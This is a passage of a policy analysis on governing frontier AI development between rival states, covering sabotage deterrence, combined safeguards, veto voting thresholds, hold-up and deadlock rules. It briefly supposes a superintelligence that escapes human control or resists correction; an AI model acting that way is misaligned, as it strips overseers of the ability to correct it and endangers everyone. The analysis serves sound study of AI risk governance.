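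Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a red line can be useful without being precise. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to war, yet nobody has taken the grid down. This example is a fair reply to the demand for exact thresholds, but it does not help a government that cannot see what its rival is doing.

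MIRI's stronger objection is that sabotage would probably only delay the project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could return to the last undamaged copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises that MIRI's critic watched, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them.

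Sabotage that only delays the leader deters it much less than sabotage that defeats it. In the earlier case, where s is 0.5, W is 3 and C is 1, a leader that could rebuild its project after sabotage and still expect 60% of the prize would get 1.8 − 1, or 0.8. That is more than it would get by complying, so even certain sabotage would not deter it.

The rival would have to threaten something worse to deter such a leader. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

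*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, is among the critiques that compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it does not need the guaranteed retaliation that prevents nuclear war. They also argue that states would be tempted to sabotage a superintelligence project even if nobody recommended it, and that clear warnings and inspections would make sabotage less likely to end in war. They are probably right about the temptation. But if sabotage mainly delays a project, it works better as a way to bring the leading party back to negotiations than as a permanent veto.

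*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. Countries that fear the leader could do the same by protecting their power grids, communications and nuclear forces against AI-assisted attack. The leader would then gain less from breaking a veto, because these countries would be harder to dominate, though resilience would not itself give them a veto.

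### Combining the safeguards

Patell and Guest expect any single measure to be inadequate but think several together might reassure an adversary. If three safeguards each had an independent 30% chance of stopping a defecting leader, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%, just above the 62.5% needed when the prize is 3.

The safeguards may not be independent, because kill switches, inspectors and hardware limits could all depend on access to American data centres. The US government could expel the inspectors and seal the buildings on the same day. If there were a 50% chance that this disabled all three safeguards, the chance of stopping the leader would fall to about 33%. Adding a fourth safeguard at the same sites would not help much.

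The allies would do better to combine measures with different weaknesses. Data centres in Canada or Japan, pieces of a key kept in several capitals, and the Dutch supply of lithography machines are outside American territory, so the United States could not disable them by taking over buildings at home. It would have to do without them or act against several allies at once, which would give the others earlier warning.

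## Hold-up and paralysis

A veto can do harm even if the leading party respects it. A member might refuse a safe training run because it misjudges the danger or wants a favour. Repeated refusals can also leave an organisation unable to decide anything, including how to respond to a new danger. Countries that want a veto therefore have to choose how many refusals are enough to block a decision.

### The cost of a higher threshold

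The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing who will be in the majority on future decisions. The best rule for that person minimises the sum of external costs and decision costs. External costs are the harm the person expects from other people's decisions. They fall as the required number of votes rises, and reach zero under unanimity, when the person can block anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the required number of votes, very steeply near unanimity.

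On this reasoning, more dangerous decisions need higher thresholds, so a training run that could kill everyone seems clearly to require unanimous consent. But unanimity removes external costs only if private actions require it as well as collective ones, so it fully protects people only when training is banned by default. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock count a failure to act together as a cost in itself.

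A simple model shows how quickly high thresholds block decisions. Suppose each member decides independently and has the same chance of refusing a run.

| Votes needed | Approval if each member refuses 10% of the time | Approval if each member refuses 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 81% | 49% |
| Six of nine | 99% | 73% |
| Eight of nine | 77% | 20% |
| Nine of nine | 39% | 4% |

Nine fairly cautious governments would approve almost nothing by unanimity, but nearly three quarters of runs if six votes were enough.

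A high approval rate is good only if the runs are safe. Suppose each of the nine refuses 10% of safe runs and 60% of dangerous ones. If approval requires six votes, about 10% of dangerous runs go ahead. Requiring eight votes cuts that to 0.4%, and requiring unanimity cuts it to 0.03% but also blocks 61% of safe runs. If one run in ten is dangerous, and approving a dangerous run is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, eight of nine is the best rule. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when approving a dangerous run is about 1,000 times as bad. People who expect a mistake to cause extinction would put the ratio far higher than that, while people who expect serious but recoverable accidents might prefer requiring fewer votes.

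Real governments don't decide independently, because they read the same intelligence and follow their allies. China cast 15 vetoes in the UN Security Council from 2007 to 2025, all of them together with Russia, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). If all nine members in the example always voted alike, every voting rule would approve 90% of safe runs and 40% of dangerous ones. The extra members would add no protection, so a council gains more from members with different advisers and interests than from a larger number of similar ones.

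Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this mainly to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, rather than to selfish great powers or weak international law. According to Forethought, they predict that similar states will accept lower voting thresholds, presumably because being outvoted harms them less.

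The United States and China are very different. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a sharply divided group would find the bargaining needed for near-unanimity too difficult, but would fear harmful decisions too much to accept anything less. They conclude that such a group should make fewer decisions together. For the United States and China, this favours a short agreement about the most dangerous training over a joint body that governs AI in general.

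A state without a veto may ask for a right to leave instead. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, and found that exit clauses were more common in those that use majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. However, leaving would offer little protection against superintelligence, because a country outside the organisation would be no safer from a system that escaped control.

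### Honest refusals and hold-up

Members also refuse strategically, which a fixed probability of refusal cannot capture. A member refuses honestly when it thinks a training run is too dangerous. Hold-up means withholding consent to extract a concession unrelated to the reason the consent is required.

Suppose nine states must agree unanimously to a training run that would earn each of them $10 billion. Tests suggest the run is safe, and eight states vote for it. The ninth state's scientists also think it is safe, but its government refuses unless the others abolish their tariffs on its beef. This demand is hold-up because it is unrelated to safety, unlike a request for another month of tests. The other eight would together lose $80 billion without the run, so they would do better to accept any demand that cost them less than that.

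Buchanan and Tullock describe each voter under unanimity as having a monopoly on an essential resource, their own consent. The last member to agree can demand the most, because the others get none of the benefit until it signs. Every member therefore has a reason to wait. A holdout can also demand more after the others have built the data centres, since a refusal would leave expensive chips idle. A project should obtain as much consent as it can before it spends the money.

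If eight votes are enough, the eight states can ignore the beef demand. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar effect in towns where owners of 20% of the nearby properties can block a change to the planning rules. A stubborn owner there is more likely to accept compensation because they might not find enough allies to block the change.

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models this kind of bargaining mathematically. In each round, every player can publicly commit to rejecting any deal that gives them less than a chosen share. Each commitment then holds or fails by chance. A randomly chosen player proposes a division of the benefits, and if too few players accept, they try again in the next round, when the benefits are worth less to them.

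Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium in which every player makes the largest possible demand and hopes that everyone else's commitment fails. They can then reach a deal only if at most one commitment holds. If each commitment has an even chance of holding, three players reach a deal in half of all rounds, but nine do so in only about 2%. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that unanimity is especially damaging when sessions are far apart. A treaty council that met once a year would have this problem.

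The delay disappears under any threshold below unanimity, even one that allows only one player to be left out. The proposer leaves out whoever demands the most, so the players compete to demand less. In the model, a voting rule can therefore keep most of the protection of unanimity and still allow quick agreement.

This solution doesn't work if one member is indispensable. MIRI's draft agreement would need both the United States and China to agree to every major change, so neither could replace the other with a partner that demands less. In the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, a two-thirds majority would be impossible without the United States. An all-but-one rule among the founders would stop Canada or New Zealand from holding up the project, but the United States could still do so. The model also covers only how members divide a known benefit, and leaves out the harm a decision might do to an outvoted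 member.

In practice, honest refusal is hard to distinguish from hold-up. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, Turkey objected on security grounds, saying they tolerated Kurdish groups it considered terrorist. But Turkey also wanted American F-16 fighter jets, and Miettinen and Vanberg cite observers who saw its public stance as an attempt to extract concessions. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, and within days the US government approved a $23 billion sale of the jets. A state could attach an unrelated demand to a genuine worry about an AI model, and other governments might not know which mattered more to it.

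### Paying for consent

Side payments can help when a decision benefits the group but harms one member. If a training run would bring eight states $80 billion and cost the ninth $2 billion, the eight could pay it $3 billion and everyone would gain. But if the ninth state only pretended to lose from the run, the payment would reward it for lying, and several other members might invent objections at the next vote to get payments of their own. Agreeing on fixed shares of the profits in advance would reduce this temptation because a member could not increase its share by refusing to approve a run.

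Payment is more dangerous when the objection is about safety. A member that thinks a run has a one in a hundred chance of escaping human control could accept money and vote yes, but the run would be no safer, and everyone outside the council would bear the same risk. The council would also have bought off the member most likely to have spotted the problem. A sensible rule would let members trade money for commercial concessions, but allow only changes to the run itself, such as more tests or tighter limits on its use, in exchange for dropping a safety objection.

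Posner and Sykes suggest that quadratic voting could in theory solve some of these problems. Voters pay for votes, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 unit and five cost 25. A state that cared a lot could buy five votes and defeat four states that bought one each. The money would go into a common fund, so a holdout would gain little by exaggerating its opposition. But rich states could afford more votes, which is a serious flaw when the aim is to restrain the richest member. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for organisations to adopt soon.

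Powerful states can also punish refusals. In November 1990 Yemen, an elected member of the Security Council, voted against authorising force to remove Iraq from Kuwait. The United States then cut its aid to Yemen, worth about $70 million a year. A small ally with a formal veto over American AI development would have to expect similar pressure, especially if its economy depended on American models.

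### How vetoes work unseen

Governments rarely cast formal vetoes. From the UN's founding to the end of 2025, permanent members of the Security Council cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, an average of just over three blocked texts a year. How often they use the veto depends heavily on relations between the great powers. Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s and seven in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. Britain and France have not cast one since December 1989.

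These figures understate the veto's effect because they omit drafts that states rewrote or never put to a vote after a permanent member threatened to block them. Security Council Report calls this the "pocket veto". Global Policy Forum, which monitors the UN, argues that such hidden vetoes have kept entire conflicts off the Council's agenda, including those in Chechnya, Tibet and Northern Ireland. *Beyond the Veto* (2021) finds that the permanent members also dominate the drafting of resolutions. Their formal power strengthens their informal influence, even when they don't use it.

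Equal formal vetoes don't produce equal influence. The World Trade Organization usually decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting. Yet *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) concludes that the United States and the European Community dominated the organisation and its predecessor by setting the agenda. Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but many often decide by consensus instead. A majority-voting rule may therefore go unused while members look for a compromise.

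An allied AI council might similarly go years without refusing a training run. American developers might have cancelled the runs they expected it to block, in which case the veto would be working well. Or the allies might have stopped objecting because they feared losing access to American models. The council's voting record would look the same in both cases. It would help outsiders tell which had happened if the council kept a confidential register of withdrawn and amended proposals and published it after a few years.

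### When deadlock is harmful

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a policy can change. Large changes become harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Tsebelis calls the result policy stability and doesn't assume that it is good. He argues that many veto players keep deficits high where they are already high, as in Italy, and low where they are already low, as in Switzerland. Many vetoes over AI would likewise preserve whatever rule was in place, whether a ban or permission.

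The effect of an unchanged AI rule can change quickly. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a council that can't agree to lower its computation threshold allows increasingly dangerous models. Tsebelis also expects officials and judges to become more powerful when legislators can't change the law. In an AI organisation, this power would go to the technical staff who decide what counts as a new training run.

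If training is banned by default, the best argument against deadlock is that it withholds large benefits without stopping everyone. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of deadlock would mean three million preventable deaths. Developers outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, and the first superintelligence might then come from someone less careful. Deadlock also makes the veto harder to enforce, because the leader has less to gain from keeping its promise. In the earlier calculation of when a leader keeps its promise, suppose deadlock reduced the value of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance of being stopped needed to deter the leader would rise from 25% to 40%.

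The best argument for accepting deadlock is that the council can approve a run later, but nobody can reverse a fatal mistake. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by one in 2,700 would save as many lives, on average, as the three million lost to the delay. This comparison leaves out future generations. But the argument depends on someone using the year to make AI safer. If the deadlock also blocked safety research or an agreement on inspections, or if outsiders were only months behind, the delay might not reduce the risk at all.

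If training is allowed by default, deadlock removes the protection that a veto should provide, because whoever is ahead can keep training by prolonging the talks. The case for this default is that most training runs are harmless and that one suspicious government shouldn't be able to halt useful research around the world. It is reasonable to make those who want a restriction persuade the others, as long as developers can correct their mistakes afterwards. They can do that with ordinary models, but might not be able to with a system that can resist correction. The default should therefore be to allow models well below the frontier and ban those well beyond it, with a line that the technical staff can lower as methods improve.

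### Rules for breaking a deadlock

An organisation can reduce paralysis without giving up its veto, but each method gives someone a new way to exploit the rules.

| Rule | How it helps | Who might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of vetoable decisions | Leaves fewer decisions to block | Whoever makes the decisions left off the list |
| Time limit | Stops members from blocking by silence | A developer that floods the council with requests |
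| Falling threshold | Lets a smaller majority decide later | A majority that simply waits |
| Temporary emergency power | Lets an official act before members agree | A member that prefers the measure to expire |
| Stated reasons | Exposes unrelated demands | A member with a plausible excuse |
| Expert arbitration | Settles factual disputes | Whoever appoints the experts |
| Sunset clause | Forces members to reconsider old rules | Whoever benefits when the rule expires |

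ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, shows that rivals can share control of an expensive technology when each has a veto over a short list of decisions. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. Forethought reports that ITER uses weighted voting but requires unanimity for some matters, such as its budget, its director-general, new members and amendments. The project is many years late, though faulty components and the pandemic explain part of the delay. A list for AI must also contain the right decisions. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan omits the decision to start a training run, which is probably the most important one.

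**Time limits and falling thresholds.** A missed deadline could send the case to arbitrators instead of counting as consent, and the clock could start only when the developer has handed over all its test results. A voting threshold can also fall over time, as Intelsat's did after 60 days. If a training run needs eight votes at first but six later, a developer with six supporters only has to wait, so the real threshold is six. Under a default ban, a falling threshold therefore makes training easier to approve. It would protect people better if it applied to votes to extend a pause.

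**Emergency powers.** An emergency measure is weak if it lapses when members disagree, as a threshold change would after 30 days under MIRI's draft. The alternative is to keep the measure in force until members vote to end it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. After a complaint of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China disputed their legal force.

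An AI treaty could suspend a country's permission for large training runs in the same way, which would avoid the dispute over punishment that divided the powers in 1946. But a single country could then demand a favour by threatening to file a false complaint. Requiring two countries to complain, or arbitrators to find the evidence credible, would make this harder.

**Stated reasons.** Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has met to debate almost every veto in the Security Council. The vetoing states don't have to explain their votes, but all of them have chosen to speak. The debates have made vetoes more public but not obviously rarer, since the 2024 peak came two years after the debates began. States can usually find a respectable reason for a veto. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) records that China and Russia opposed action on Burma in 2007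 and Zimbabwe in 2008 on the grounds that neither country threatened international peace.

Banning unrelated demands is also difficult without a way to enforce the ban. In the UN's early years, the Soviet Union blocked many applicants for membership and offered to admit some of them if its allies could join too. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that a member could not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others. The Soviet Union carried on, and in 1955 the UN ended most of the dispute with a package deal that admitted 16 countries at once. The Charter also requires parties to some disputes to abstain from voting. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance from 1946 to 1951, but says that compliance has been extremely rare since 1960.

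Requiring members to give reasons for a veto would be more effective if arbitrators could review those reasons. If a member vetoed a training run over a safety concern, a panel of scientists could examine the evidence and overturn the veto if it found no real concern. The panel should not decide how much risk the member must accept, because that is not a scientific question. Great powers would probably resist even this limited review, and they could obstruct the panel.

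A veto over appointments can paralyse a treaty's dispute system, as it did at the WTO. Before the WTO was founded in 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO reversed the default, so a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. But members still appointed appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear cases. A losing country could then keep a ruling from gaining legal force by appealing it, because the appeal could not be heard. An AI treaty would need a way to keep its arbitration panel staffed without every member's consent, for instance by letting arbitrators stay in office until their successors arrived.

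A sunset clause gives a veto to any member that can block renewal and prefers what happens after expiry. If a ban on large training runs expires after five years unless all members renew it, a single member can end the ban by refusing. If each approval expires instead, the developer must present new evidence to continue, and a deadlock stops the training.
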